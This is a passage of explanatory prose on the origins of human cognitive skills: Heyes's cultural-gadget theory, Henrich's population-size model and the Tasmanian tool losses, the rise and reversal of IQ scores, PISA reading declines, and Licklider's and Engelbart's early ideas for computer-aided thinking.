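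Genes still provide what Heyes calls a starter kit, which she thinks is much like a chimpanzee's. Humans are more tolerant of one another than other apes are, prefer faces and voices from birth, and probably form associations faster. These differences are small, but they keep children close to adults and attentive to them, and Heyes thinks general-purpose learning can then develop the rest of their mental skills.

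Imitation is hard to explain. A boy who sees men standing with their hands clasped behind their backs can do the same, although he can't see his own hands and the feeling of clasping them is nothing like the sight of someone else doing it. Many psychologists concluded that people are born with a mechanism that translates between the sight and the feeling, partly because of a report in the 1970s that newborns copy facial expressions. But in a large study published in 2016, researchers tested newborns on 11 gestures and found no imitation of any of them.

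Heyes proposes that children learn the translation from sight to movement one movement at a time. A baby watches her hand as she closes it, smiles at a parent who smiles back, and later sees herself in a mirror. Each time, she sees a movement while making it, and her brain links the two. Eventually the sight alone can prompt the movement. She can then copy an action she has never seen before if it consists of movements she has already linked.

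If this is right, new experience should change what people imitate. Adults do not usually imitate robots, but after brief training in which they made the same movements as a robot, they imitated it as much as they imitate people. Imitation should also be tied to particular parts of the body. People who watched someone press a sequence of keys could reproduce it with their fingers in the same positions, but not with their hands crossed.

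These experiments are good evidence that associations can produce imitation, but weaker evidence about how imitation begins, because the adults could imitate other people long before the robot training.

Heyes makes a similar case for mindreading, the psychologists' term for attributing thoughts and feelings to others. A common test is whether someone can predict the behaviour of a person with a false belief, for example that a girl will look for a toy where she left it, even though someone has since moved it. Researchers gave such a test to deaf people in Nicaragua who had learned a new sign language at different stages of its development. Those who learned it when it had very few signs for mental states did worse than people ten years younger who had learned a richer version.

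The older signers had ten more years of watching people and reflecting on their own minds, so Heyes concludes that people learn mindreading largely from conversation. But the younger signers may have had better language skills, which could help with the test in other ways. Heyes acknowledges that hidden factors like this can make such comparisons misleading.

### What her critics say

Studies of eye movements suggest that apes, and infants too young to talk, can anticipate what someone with a false belief will do. If so, they can't have learned this from conversation. Heyes answers that a different mechanism may guide their gaze. A second demanding task makes adults worse at reasoning deliberately about beliefs but doesn't impair their quick, automatic responses. This supports the idea of two mechanisms, but it also narrows her claim, because culture may have built only the deliberate one.

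Andrew Whiten, who studies social learning in apes and children, doubts that children get the experience Heyes's theory of imitation requires. He says parents are usually busy cooking or changing nappies, and he knows of no evidence that they routinely copy a toddler's arm movements. Chimpanzees and orangutans can copy a person who touches the back of his head, though presumably nobody had ever copied them doing it. Heyes replies that children need to learn only the component movements, and that there is growing evidence that they do. She agrees that researchers need to know more about how often children have such experiences in everyday life.

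The evolutionary psychologist Marco Del Giudice found an error in Heyes's book. She had written that identical twins are no more alike in their ability to imitate than fraternal twins, which would suggest that genes matter little. In the study she cited, identical twins were more alike, and the researchers attributed 30% of the differences between children to genes. Another study, which she had not cited, put the figure at 45%. Heyes admitted the mistake but said that her case rested on the training experiments.

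The mistake matters less than it might seem, because Del Giudice himself argues that such figures are weak evidence of where an ability comes from. Genes account for 40–50% of the differences in people's interest in chess and aptitude for it, yet chess is plainly a cultural invention. He thinks Heyes overlooks more plausible possibilities between instinct and gadget. For example, genes might provide a basic version of an ability and guide the learning that completes it. Heyes accepts that there is a continuum, but places imitation and mindreading close to the cultural end. Her training experiments do not settle this, because training could also change an inborn ability.

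Ian Apperly, who studies mindreading, is more sympathetic but questions the comparison with reading. Readers decode marks on a page, whereas people can think about the minds of the dead or of fictional characters without any signs to decode. He suspects that culture mainly provides a long apprenticeship in working out which facts about a person are relevant. Heyes does not dispute this. But such an apprenticeship sounds more like accumulating knowledge than building a new mechanism, so it weakens the distinction between knowledge and mechanisms, which she calls grain and mills, on which her theory depends.

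### Inventions without geniuses

In *Innovation in the collective brain*, Muthukrishna and Henrich (2016) compare a society to a brain in which the people are the neurons. New ideas come from luck, from small improvements and from combining existing ideas, and all three depend on what people have learned from others. At least 22 people had invented incandescent light bulbs before Thomas Edison and Joseph Swan. Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace, who both discovered natural selection, had read the same books by Thomas Malthus and Robert Chambers and had both travelled widely among islands.

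They disagree with Heyes about where the ability to learn from others comes from. In their view, human brains tripled in size over the last few million years mainly because larger brains could acquire and store more useful knowledge, much of it from other people. They think genes therefore gave humans a special talent for social learning. Heyes thinks culture built most of that talent too.

Muthukrishna and Henrich name three things that determine how fast a population innovates: how many people its members can learn from, how accurately they learn, and how much their results vary. All three come from a mathematical model that Henrich published earlier.

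### How many learners a skill needs

Suppose that everyone in a group tries to copy its best net-maker. Most of their nets will be worse than the expert's, but now and then someone makes a better one through luck or a useful mistake, and in the next round everyone copies that person. Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, calculates how much the group's average skill changes in each round:

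change in average skill = −α + β(0.577 + ln *N*)

*N* is the number of learners, and ln *N* is its natural logarithm. α is how far the most common result falls short of the expert's, so it is large for skills that are hard to copy. β measures how widely the learners' results spread. The constant 0.577 comes from the probability curve Henrich chose for those results.

In the formula, the average copy is worse than the expert's work by α − 0.577β, but the expert was better than the average person by β ln *N*. This lead grows with *N* because the best member of a large group is usually further above its average than the best member of a small one. Average skill rises if the lead is larger than the loss in copying.

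Take α = 7 and β = 1. With 1,000 learners, ln *N* is 6.91, so average skill rises by about 0.5 in each round. With 200 learners, ln *N* is 5.30, and it falls by about 1.1. The change is zero when ln *N* = 7 − 0.577 = 6.423, which means that *N* is about 616. With fewer learners than that, the group gradually loses the skill. The threshold depends only on the ratio of α to β:

| α/β | Learners needed to maintain the skill |
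|---|---|
| 5 | about 83 |
| 7 | about 616 |
| 9 | about 4,550 |

A group that shrinks from 5,000 learners to 1,000 will therefore start to lose its hardest skills while still improving at easier ones. Its members are as intelligent as before but have fewer people to learn from.

More accurate learning reduces α, so teaching and writing can make up for having fewer people. A larger β also helps, because people who make more varied mistakes are more likely to hit on an improvement. This is one reason more contact is not always better. Muthukrishna and Henrich point out that if everyone can see and copy the same few people, the group may lose the variety it needs.

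### The loss of tools in Tasmania

Henrich developed the model to explain why Tasmanians had so few kinds of tools. Between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago, rising seas cut the island off from Australia. When Europeans arrived, Tasmanians had about 24 kinds of tools. Aboriginal Australians across the strait had almost all of these and hundreds more, including boomerangs, nets and sewn bark canoes.

Archaeologists have found that some of the difference came from losses. At one Tasmanian site, there was one bone tool for every three stone tools 7,000 years ago, but only one for every fifteen by 4,000 years ago. About 3,500 years ago the bone tools disappeared. Stone tools, meanwhile, became slightly finer. The model predicts this pattern if bone tools, or the things people made with them, were harder to learn to make.

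Henrich estimates that about 800 Tasmanians at a time were learning a given craft. With that many learners, a group would lose skills whose α/β is above about 7.3. But he had no measurements of α or β for any of these tools, so he could not predict which ones the Tasmanians would lose.

Some of the evidence is disputed. Fish bones disappear from Tasmanian sites about 3,800 years ago, and most archaeologists think people stopped fishing. Everett Bassett argues that the bones may have come from the stomachs of seals that people had butchered. Henrich answers that it would be just as puzzling if Tasmanians had never fished, because people in similar places did.

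Others have suggested that Tasmanians gave up tools they no longer needed. Grease and ochre, for example, might have protected them from the cold better than clothes. Henrich compares them with the people of Tierra del Fuego, who lived in a similar but colder climate, ate similar food, and had bows, nets, barbed spears and sewn capes. The Fuegians also had contact with larger populations to the north. The comparison makes it unlikely that climate explains the whole pattern, though the two peoples differed in other ways besides contact.

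### Does population size really matter?

In 2016 the philosopher Krist Vaesen and three archaeologists argued in "Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity" that models like Henrich's link population to technology only under implausible conditions. In particular, people in small societies often learn crafts from their parents rather than from the best craftsman around. They also argued that the evidence contradicts the models, since the complexity of hunter-gatherers' tools seems to depend more on environment than on population size.

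Henrich's original article also modeled people who copy the best person a fraction *p* of the time and a parent the rest of the time. He concluded that learning from parents slows change but leaves the threshold the same. This holds only if children who copy their parents lose no skill on average. If they lose as much as people who copy an expert, the formula becomes −α + β(0.577 + *p* ln *N*). With α/β at 7 and *p* at one half, the threshold rises from 616 learners to about 380,000. Children who spend years working beside a parent probably lose less than that, but the example shows how much the model depends on details that are hard to observe in living societies, let alone prehistoric ones.

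Henrich, Boyd and colleagues replied in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution* (2016) that the critics had ignored studies linking population size to innovation and to the complexity of languages. Muthukrishna and Henrich cite several such studies. For example, a city twice as large has more than twice as many new patents. This may be because people there exchange more ideas, but inventors also move to large cities. In 11 European languages, Muthukrishna and Henrich found that the more speakers a language had, the more closely word length matched how much information each word carries. The correlation was 0.83, though they call this result preliminary.

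Henrich's model also concerns the number of people who learn from one another, which may be much larger than a single band of hunter-gatherers. In that case, counting each band's members is a poor test of the model. But the hypothesis becomes very hard to refute unless researchers can measure contact between groups independently.

Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd compared the fishing tools of ten island societies in Oceania, where the sea makes it easier to tell populations apart. The societies ranged from Malekula, with about 1,100 people and 13 kinds of tools, to Hawaii, with about 275,000 people and 71 kinds. Larger populations had more kinds of tools and more complex ones, and so did islands in closer contact with others. This is better evidence than Tasmania, because the theory came first and the comparison covers more than one case, but ten societies are too few to rule out many other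 explanations.

### Copying in the laboratory

Experimenters can avoid the problem of other differences between societies by choosing the size of each group themselves. In 2013 Maxime Derex and colleagues had groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16 people play a computer game in which they made either arrowheads, which were fairly easy, or fishing nets, which were harder. All the players first saw how to make both. Larger groups were more likely to retain the knowledge of how to make the net and to improve on what they had seen.

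Muthukrishna and colleagues tested what happens when people lose access to teachers. They started with experts and had each new generation learn from the one before. Skill fell faster and further when learners had fewer people to copy. These results are good evidence that the mechanism in Henrich's model can work, but they don't show how much it mattered in populations of thousands over several millennia.

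Derex, Boyd and two colleagues later asked whether people need to understand a device to improve it. *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel* describes their 2019 experiment, in which students tried to make a wheel roll down a one-metre track as fast as possible. The wheel had four spokes with a movable weight on each. Moving the weights towards the centre makes the wheel easier to spin, and placing them unevenly can give it a better start.

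Each student had five attempts and then passed the last two settings, with their speeds, to the next student. There were 14 chains of five students. By the end, the average speed had risen from about 124 to 146 metres per hour, so the wheel took about 25 seconds to reach the bottom instead of 29. The highest possible speed was about 154. After their attempts, the students predicted which wheel would be faster in each of ten pairs. The first students in the chains got about 4.6 right on average and the last about 4.5, so their understanding had not improved along with the wheel.

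In another 14 chains, students could also pass on a written explanation of how the wheel worked, but their wheels did not improve any faster. Most of the explanations were wrong or covered only one of the two principles. Students who received an explanation of one principle understood that principle better and the other worse, apparently because they tried a narrower range of settings.

The researcher Olivier Morin objected, in Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It*, that the students had not moved the weights at random. They avoided settings that would obviously slow the wheel, so they must have understood something. Derex and his colleagues accept that intelligence plays some part, but Boyd thinks the evidence as a whole favours culture. A wheel with four weights is also an easy case for copying, because each attempt takes half a minute and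 produces an exact score. Newton could not have arrived at fractional exponents this way, because he had to understand the rule for whole-number exponents to extend it.

*Paradox of diversity in the collective brain* makes the more moderate claim that people usually partly understand the things they use, which is enough for small improvements. It also argues that large advances seldom come from reasoning about causes alone and more often come from luck or from combining existing ideas.

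### Better minds or more of them

If Heyes is right, people have gained abilities that work without any tool and that they use in nearly everything they do. Imitation and mindreading also help people to teach and learn, so each generation that becomes better at them can pass on more, including further gadgets. Minds would then have improved the means by which they improve, though nobody designed the process. It would also have been slow. Heyes suggests it began about 250,000 years ago, and Brown, in *Is cultural evolution always fast?*, questions whether gadgets could evolve rapidly and adaptively at all.

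If human thinking improves mainly through the collective brain, individuals need not become more able. In Henrich's model, Tasmanians and mainland Australians are equally able, and their tools differ because they had different numbers of people to learn from. This is close to Chollet's view that most human intelligence lies outside any one brain. The loop can still feed itself, because better tools support more people, who then invent more tools. But Henrich's formula is logarithmic, so each added learner contributes less. With α/β at 7, going from a million learners to a billion does not quite double the rate of improvement. Henrich and Muthukrishna (2023), in *What makes us smart*, argue that legal, political and scientific institutions can also make a crowd wiser by controlling how its members share and judge information.

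Muthukrishna and Henrich think that individuals change too. Someone who grows up with wheels, for example, can more easily think of a pulley. They cite an experiment in which researchers left honey in holes drilled into logs for wild chimpanzees to find. Chimpanzees from communities that already used sticks as tools made sticks to reach the honey. Those from communities without such tools failed, and even when the researchers left a stick in the hole, they ignored it or threw it away. Muthukrishna and Henrich believe that human culture similarly equips people with ways of thinking, and that this helps explain why IQ scores rose in the twentieth century.

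## The rise and stall of IQ scores

For decades in the twentieth century, IQ scores rose by about three points every ten years. Psychologists call this the Flynn effect, after James Flynn, a political scientist in New Zealand who documented it in the 1980s. Muthukrishna and Henrich attribute the rise partly to culture. People take these tests without books or computers, so the rise looks like a gain that whole populations keep even when they aren't using their tools. But it is unclear how much of it is better reasoning, and in several countries scores have stopped rising or begun to fall.

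### A hundred years of gains

An IQ score compares a person with a sample of the population. Test publishers set the sample's average at 100, and after ten or twenty years they replace the test and recruit a new sample. People who take both versions usually score higher on the old one, because its sample did worse than people do now. In the United States, this difference can decide whether someone is executed, because courts may not sentence a person with an intellectual disability to death. The guidelines for diagnosing one call for subtracting 0.3 points from a person's score for every year since the publisher tested its sample, according to Winter, Trudel and Kaufman's *Wait, Where's the Flynn Effect on the WAIS-5?* (2024).

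Pietschnig and Voracek (2015), in *One Century of Global IQ Gains*, combined results from almost four million people in 31 countries, covering the years 1909 to 2013. The gains depended on what a test measured:

| Kind of test | Gain per decade |
|---|---|
| Fluid: solving new problems, such as completing a pattern | 4.1 points |
| Spatial: rotating shapes in the mind | 3.0 points |
| Full-scale: an average across several abilities | 2.8 points |
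| Crystallized: knowledge, such as vocabulary | 2.1 points |

Over the whole period, full-scale IQ rose by nearly 30 points, or two standard deviations. By the standards of 2013, the average person of 1909 would have scored about 70, roughly where doctors start to consider a diagnosis of intellectual disability, and half the population would have scored lower. Hardly anyone believes that half the adults of 1909 were intellectually disabled, so a point gained between generations can't mean the same as a point of difference between two people today.

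The gains were also uneven. Fluid scores rose by 0.93 points a year from 1924 to 1935, but by only 0.20 a year between 1938 and 1952. The rate then rose to 0.43 before slowing to 0.22 after 1985. Crystallized scores almost stopped rising after 1987. These changes were far too quick for evolution to have caused them, so the cause must be something in people's surroundings.

### Schools, food and habits of thought

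Schooling has the best evidence behind it. People who stay in school longer have higher IQs, but they may have stayed because they were already good at such tests. *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability* describes a Norwegian reform that avoids this problem. Between 1955 and 1972, the government raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine, and some districts made the change years before others, more or less at random. Researchers compared the military test scores of more than 100,000 men from early and late districts and estimated that an extra year of schooling added 3.7 IQ points.

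*A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect* reports three estimates by the psychologists Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob, who pooled studies of more than 600,000 people. Children who had started school a year earlier than others of almost the same age scored 5.23 points higher. An extra year of basic education added 2.06 points, and a year of higher education 1.20. The last figure is the least reliable, because it comes from comparing students with other people after adjusting for an earlier IQ score. Any single test measures ability imprecisely, so some of the original difference remains after the adjustment and can be mistaken for an effect of university.

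School seems to improve thinking as well as knowledge. Judd, Sauce and Klingberg (2022), in *Schooling substantially improves intelligence*, studied 6,567 children aged 9 to 11 and found that extra schooling raised their scores for working memory and fluid reasoning. Two years of schooling made more difference to scores than whether a child's family was richer or poorer.

If the average person's basic education grew by five years over the century, a gain of 2.06 points per year of schooling would account for about ten of the thirty points. Schooling can't easily account for the rest. Pietschnig and Voracek cite gains among children too young for school, and large gains that remain after researchers adjust for education. Crystallized scores also rose least, although one would expect schooling to raise them most, because schools spend much of their time teaching knowledge.

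Better health and nutrition could explain IQ gains in early childhood. In 1990 the psychologist Richard Lynn argued that nutrition was the main cause, though Flynn later doubted that it had contributed much in rich countries since about 1950. Gains were larger where economies grew faster, and they fell from about 0.72 points a year between the world wars to 0.21 during the Second World War. Pietschnig and Voracek suggest that hunger and stress caused the wartime slump, but they did not test this, and war also disrupts schooling.

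Several other proposed causes account for too little of the rise. One is modern technology, but children in rural Kenya made large gains with little access to it. People have also become more willing to guess when they don't know an answer, but substantial gains remain after researchers allow for this. Marriage between people from more distant places could have added at most about three points in fifty years.

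Flynn came to think that people had learned to use their minds differently. He gave the example of a question of a kind found in many IQ tests, "What do dogs and rabbits have in common?" Test-takers get credit for answering that both are mammals. Flynn thought someone in 1900 would more likely have said that you use dogs to hunt rabbits, and would have found it too trivial to mention that both are mammals. Modern schools and jobs train people to sort things into abstract categories and to reason about situations they have never met. Flynn pointed out that between 1947 and 2002 American children gained about 24 points on questions about similarities, but only two to four on arithmetic, general information and vocabulary.

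Flynn's explanation accounts for why abstract tests show the largest gains, which schooling in general and nutrition do not. But the evidence for it is mostly that pattern and Luria's interviews. The later distant-planet experiment suggests that people like Luria's villagers could already reason abstractly. If Flynn is right, much of the rise may be a change in how people interpret the questions, which can raise scores a lot without an equally large change in ability.

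### A loop that settles

Genetic influence on IQ makes it hard to explain the rise by changes in environment. If genes account for 75% of the variation in IQ among adults of one generation, environment accounts for at most 25%. IQ scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, so the standard deviation due to environment is at most half that, or 7.5 points. To raise the average by 30 points, environment would have to improve by at least four of these smaller standard deviations. The average person today would then need a better environment than all but about one in 30,000 people had in 1909.

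The economist William Dickens and Flynn proposed a solution in 2001, which they illustrated with basketball. A boy who is slightly taller and quicker than his classmates enjoys the game more, so he plays more. He makes the school team, gets coaching, and ends up far better than his classmates. If he has an identical twin in another town, the same thing probably happens to him. A researcher comparing the twins would attribute the whole difference between them and other boys to genes, although most of it came from practice and coaching. Surroundings can therefore have a large effect even when twin studies seem to show a small one.

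Dickens and Flynn added that people are part of each other's surroundings. When television made basketball more popular, the average player improved, so everyone faced better opponents and improved further. They thought reasoning worked the same way. If jobs and schools demand a little more of people, they have more demanding conversations and expect more of their children and colleagues, who improve in turn.

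In this feedback loop, each gain in scores improves people's surroundings enough to produce another gain *k* times as large, where *k* is the feedback factor. If an outside change, such as longer schooling, raises scores by 2 points and *k* is 0.8, the next gain is 1.6 points.

| Rounds | Total gain |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 points |
| 2 | 3.6 points |
| 5 | 6.7 points |
| 10 | 8.9 points |
| 20 | 9.9 points |
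| No end | 10 points |

The loop multiplies the first gain by 1/(1 − 0.8), or five, and then scores stop rising. In Dickens and Flynn's model, *k* has to stay below 1. Otherwise a boy with a tiny head start would pull away from his classmates without limit, which nobody observes. For scores to rise for a century, new changes must keep coming from outside the loop. Once they stop, scores level off. The loop also magnifies the effect of slightly worse surroundings, so a change that at first lowers scores by one point eventually lowers them by five.

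The model reconciles seemingly conflicting facts well, but nobody has measured *k* for reasoning, and the 0.8 above is only an illustration. Adults have gained more than children, which fits the model because adults have more choice over their company and work, but longer schooling could also explain the difference. Dickens and Flynn thought their model explained why the IQ gains from preschool programmes tend to fade after children leave, because a child who returns to less demanding surroundings loses what was sustaining the gain. Pietschnig and Voracek think such multipliers help explain why some abilities rose more than others, though they give other causes more credit for the overall trend.

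The loop is unusual among the cases so far because people's improved thinking directly improves other people's thinking, without a new tool. Yet even with a *k* as high as 0.8, it levels off.

### Did ability rise, or only test skill?

To compare two generations, a test must measure the same ability in the same way in both. Psychologists call this condition measurement invariance. It holds if two people with the same ability have the same chance of answering each question correctly, whichever generation they belong to.

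An old vocabulary test can make a later generation seem worse with words even if its vocabulary is just as good. For example, a young man in the 1950s who knew three quarters of the words in common use might get 15 right on a 20-word test. Fifty years later, four of the test's words have dropped out of the language. A young man with an equally good vocabulary knows 12 of the other 16 and correctly guesses one of the old ones, so he scores 13.

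In France, researchers reported in 2015 that IQ scores had fallen between 1999 and 2009. *Increasing IQ Test Scores and Decreasing g* (Andrzejewski, Oberleiter and colleagues, 2024) reports that a second analysis found no decline in ability. Scores had fallen because some questions had become harder for the later group for reasons other than ability.

The same problem affects gains in scores. *Are intelligence tests measurement invariant over time?* (Wicherts, Dolan and colleagues, 2004) examined five intelligence tests and found that none was measurement invariant across generations. The rise in scores was therefore not simply a rise in the abilities the tests were meant to measure.

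Norway has some of the best data on this question, because its armed forces have given conscripts the same test since 1954. It has three parts, in which the men complete patterns of shapes, judge which words are similar and solve mathematical problems. *Reevaluating the Flynn effect, and the reversal* (Nordmo, Norrøne and Lang-Ree, 2025) reanalysed the scores and found that overall results rose until 1993, mainly because conscripts did better on the patterns. Results then fell because conscripts did worse on the words and the mathematics. Neither the rise nor the fall reflected a change in general mental ability, which is whatever leads people who do well on one kind of test to do well on the others.

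RiotIQ, in a summary also titled *Reevaluating the Flynn effect, and the reversal*, adds that pattern-test scores have held steady since the peak, while mathematics scores have fallen below their 1957 level. Nordmo and his colleagues reportedly blame outdated words and schools teaching less calculation by hand.

*Generational IQ test score changes and the positive manifold of intelligence* (Oberleiter, Wurzer and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the distinction with a decathlete who trains for a single event. His total score rises at first, but he has not become better at athletics in general. Similarly, the Norwegian conscripts improved on one subtest and later got worse on two others.

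The blogger Cremieux, in *The Demise of the Flynn Effect*, concludes from such results that the effect is essentially a problem of method and that the population has hardly changed. This goes too far, because a generation that is better at finding the rule in an unfamiliar pattern may have gained something real, if narrow, even though the reanalysis shows that general ability did not drive the scores. Similarly, *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability* followed about 1,100 Scots from age 11 to 70 and found that education was associated with better scores on particular tests but not with higher general ability, yet few people would say that those Scots had learned nothing at school.

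Evidence that the gains carry over to life outside the test would help. Pietschnig and Voracek mention that top chess players have become younger and that scientists publish more papers and patents. But young chess players now train with computers, and there are many more scientists than there used to be.

### Falling scores

The rise in IQ scores has slowed or reversed in many countries. Winter and colleagues compared 284 Americans' scores on the newest adult version of the most widely used IQ test with their scores on an older test, and found a gain of only 1.2 points a decade. *The secular trend of intelligence test scores*, a study of Danish conscripts, cites reviews that report falling scores in 13 countries.

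The Norwegian economists Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg found both the rise and the fall in IQ scores among brothers from the same families. *Flynn effect and its reversal are both environmentally caused* (2018) compared brothers among conscripts born between 1962 and 1991. Some writers have blamed the fall on immigration or on less intelligent people having more children. Brothers have the same parents, so if scores fell only because different families were having children, younger brothers should not score lower for being born later. According to TheScienceBreaker's *Norwegian IQ scores are falling but genes are not to blame*, the trends within and across families matched completely after statistical adjustments, and men with lower scores were not having more children than others.

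The comparison of brothers is strong evidence that environment caused both trends, but it doesn't identify which parts of the environment were responsible. It also doesn't show that reasoning declined, because the scores come from the same Norwegian test. Words that had fallen out of use would make that test harder for a younger brother even if he reasoned as well as his older brother.

*Measurement-Invariant Fluid Anti-Flynn Effects in Population—Representative German Student Samples (2012–2022)* (Oberleiter, Patzl and colleagues, 2024) compared 19,474 German students aged about 15 who took a test of figural reasoning in 2012, 2018 or 2022. The students had 14 minutes to solve 16 problems. In each, they worked out the rule behind a sequence of shapes and chose the next two. Scores fell by 4.68 to 5.17 IQ points a decade. The test was measurement-invariant, meaning that it measured the same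 ability in the same way each year. Most of the fall came before 2018, with an effect size of 0.25 to 0.33, compared with 0.05 to 0.09 afterwards, so the pandemic was not the main cause.

The result is striking because scores for this kind of reasoning had risen most. But the 2012 students worked on paper, and the later groups worked on computers. Oberleiter and colleagues argue that the invariance check rules out this change as the cause, but the check detects only changes that make some problems harder than others. It can't distinguish a fall in ability from a change that made all the problems harder by the same amount, or from a general loss of interest in doing well on a test that doesn't count towards a grade.

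In Austria, by contrast, Andrzejewski and colleagues found gains on all six parts of an intelligence test between 2005 and 2018, with effect sizes from 0.21 to 0.91, in a study of 1,392 people aged 14 to 85. Scores also rose on most tests among Austrian air force pilots and air traffic controllers between 1992 and 2016, though this sample had only 204 people, all selected by the military for their ability.

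*No Age of Inattention* (Lesigang, Pietschnig and colleagues, 2026) tested whether Austrian adults are worse at paying attention than they were at the start of the century. It matched people tested between 2000 and 2004 with similar people tested in 2025. The later group was slightly better at picking out relevant information (*d* = 0.12), about the same at ignoring distractions and possibly worse at concentrating for a long time (*d* = −0.27). These changes are small, even though most people acquired a smartphone during this period.

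Older Europeans' test scores are still rising. SHARE-ERIC's *Europe's older adults are getting smarter each generation* covers more than 128,000 people over 50 in 22 countries between 2005 and 2022. The number of animals they could name in a minute rose by the equivalent of about 4 IQ points a decade, and their immediate recall of a list of words rose by 3.2. Basic arithmetic improved by less than one point. The gains shrank considerably once the researchers adjusted for age and education.

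These results need not conflict with falling scores among the young. People who were 65 in 2022 were born around 1957 and went to school while education was expanding across Europe, so older people's scores partly reflect improvements made half a century ago. The changes also differ by ability. *Domain-specific patterns of the Flynn effect*, which combines more than 3,000 comparisons from 1909 to 2025, found trends ranging from a loss of 0.11 points a year to a gain of 0.30. It also reports that many tests do not measure the same thing over time.

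### Reading scores, screens and AI

School test scores have fallen more widely. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, tests 15-year-olds in reading, mathematics and science through its Programme for International Student Assessment (PISA). About 760,000 students in 91 countries and economies took part in 2025. Average reading scores in OECD member countries fell by 28 points between 2015 and 2025, which the OECD (2026) equates with about one and a half years of learning. Half of that fall came after 2022. In *International launch of PISA 2025*, Cormann (2026) called this later drop the biggest between two rounds of the test.

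PISA measures what students have learned, so a drop in PISA scores is not a drop in IQ. PISA's designers originally set the scale's standard deviation at 100 points, so the ten-year drop has a *d* of roughly 0.28, somewhat smaller than the German decline in figural reasoning.

The OECD's *Student performance in PISA 2025* looks at which questions students got wrong and finds that they had growing difficulty with long texts. Between 2018 and 2022, their scores fell more on questions about evaluating a text than on those about finding a single fact in it. The share of "hasty readers", who answered simple questions quickly and wrongly, rose from almost 7% in 2018 to 11% in 2025. Students also said they had put less effort into the test. Some of the decline may therefore reflect less willingness to work at a hard text rather than less ability to understand it, although students who never make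 the effort will eventually lose some of that ability.

The length of school closures during the pandemic explains little of the fall in reading scores. Sweden kept its schools open in the spring of 2020, and its reading scores later fell by about 21 points. Costa Rica closed its schools for around 20 weeks and had no significant change. Reading scores had already peaked in about 2012.

Screens are a popular explanation, and the timing fits. Teenagers read less for pleasure than they used to and spend more time on social media, and reading short posts may be poor practice for reading long texts. Oberleiter and colleagues speculate that German students spend less time on maps, puzzles and drawing because of their devices. But many other things changed in the same years. Classrooms became more disorderly and students missed more school. Andreas Schleicher, the OECD's education director, writes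 "We cannot say for sure" in its *Foreword* to the results, but suggests that digital reading may be part of the cause.

Chatbots can't have started the decline, because they came into wide use only at the end of 2022. The OECD's *PISA 2025 Results (Volume I)* reports that students who used AI for tasks such as summarizing texts scored about 20 points lower in science than those who did not, but that weekly users of AI for general purposes did about as well as non-users. Weaker students may be more likely to ask AI for summaries, so only experiments can show whether chatbots affect learning.

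### How far surroundings can raise a score

During the twentieth century, changes in people's surroundings raised measured reasoning across whole populations, with no change in their genes and no tools used during the test. Decades of schooling, better health and more abstract work raised national averages on reasoning tests by more than a standard deviation, whereas the abacus lessons in Vadodara had no such effect.

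This seems to have limits. *Cognitive Testing Practices for Basic Military Training in the Nordic Countries* notes that Danish conscripts' gains from the 1950s to the 1980s were largest among those with low scores. We would expect this if the country was mostly repairing poor schooling and poor health, which would leave less to repair later. Denmark and Finland, two of the first countries where scores fell, are among the richest in the world. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob's estimates also get smaller at later stages of education, though differences between the studies may explain part of that.

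Chollet could fairly cite this history as a case in which minds improved without an intelligence explosion. But people got better at using the brains they had, and the tests don't show how much of that improvement was general.

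## Engelbart and Licklider's plan to amplify intelligence with computers

In the early 1960s, two American researchers proposed using computers to raise people's intellectual ability. The psychologist J. C. R. Licklider wanted people and computers to solve problems as partners. Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) in California, planned a laboratory whose members would build tools that helped them build better tools.

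### Where a scientist's working day went

In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, Licklider (1960) says he could find no study that timed the mental work of a scientist or engineer, so he tried to log his own in the spring and summer of 1957. He soon noticed that he was mainly keeping records, and he gave up on the level of detail he had planned.

Licklider spent about 85% of his "thinking" time getting into a position to think. He once needed to compare six experiments on how well people understand speech against background noise, but no two experimenters had measured the noise in the same way. He spent several hours converting their figures, then saw what he needed to know in a few seconds. He also admitted that he chose what to work on largely by how much clerical labour it would take.

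The computers of 1960 were little help with this, because users had to work out the whole problem in advance. Licklider imagined a commander who wants advice during a battle. The commander formulates his problem one day, spends the next with a programmer, and receives a sheet of paper 20 feet long a week later, after the battle has ended. Licklider wanted a much closer partnership between people and computers, which he called symbiosis, after the relationship between the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it. People would set goals, think of hypotheses and judge results. The computer would turn the hypotheses into models, test them against data, plot graphs and look things up.

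If his log was typical, a computer that did all the clerical work instantly would cut 100 hours of work to 15, so a scientist could get through nearly seven times as much. One that only halved the time spent on clerical work would raise output by 74%. But Licklider had logged only his own work, and he knew that this was a poor sample. Some of the clerical work that took up 85% of his time may also have been useful, since someone who converts figures by hand may notice what is wrong with an experiment.

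Licklider did not expect the partnership between people and computers to be permanent. He thought machines would eventually outdo the brain at most kinds of thinking, and he cited an Air Force study group's estimate that machines would not do much military problem solving on their own before 1980. That left about five years to develop the partnership and fifteen to use it, though he added that the fifteen "may be 10 or 500".

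### Writing with a brick

Engelbart (1962), in *Augmenting Human Intellect*, a report for the US Air Force, describes a person's intellectual ability as the product of a system made up of the person, a language, artifacts such as pencils and computers, methods of working, and training in how to use them all. Engelbart accepted the term "intelligence amplification" for his goal, but said that the amplified intelligence would belong to the whole system and that the term did not mean raising anyone's native intelligence. Norman later took the same view of the shopper with a list.

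Engelbart thought that a small change in one part of the system could alter much of the rest. He imagined a typewriter with a pen-like reader that would copy any line of text the writer passed it over. A writer could then assemble a new draft from pieces of old ones. Because redrafting would take little effort, the writer could set down thoughts in any order and sort them out later, which would make more complicated arguments manageable. In notes on the report, Michael Nielsen (2015) gives the writing program Scrivener as a modern example, because it keeps research notes apart from the draft. A disciplined writer could do this without Scrivener, but Nielsen thinks this minor feature greatly improves the results.

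To find out how much depends on such tools, Engelbart made one worse. He tied a pencil to a brick and timed how long it took to write "Augmentation is fundamentally a matter of organization". *Augmenting Human Intellect* gives these times, from which the speeds follow:

| Method | Time | Words per minute |
|---|---|---|
| Typewriter | 7 seconds | 60 |
| Pencil | 20 seconds | 21 |
| Pencil tied to a brick, large letters | 42 seconds | 10 |
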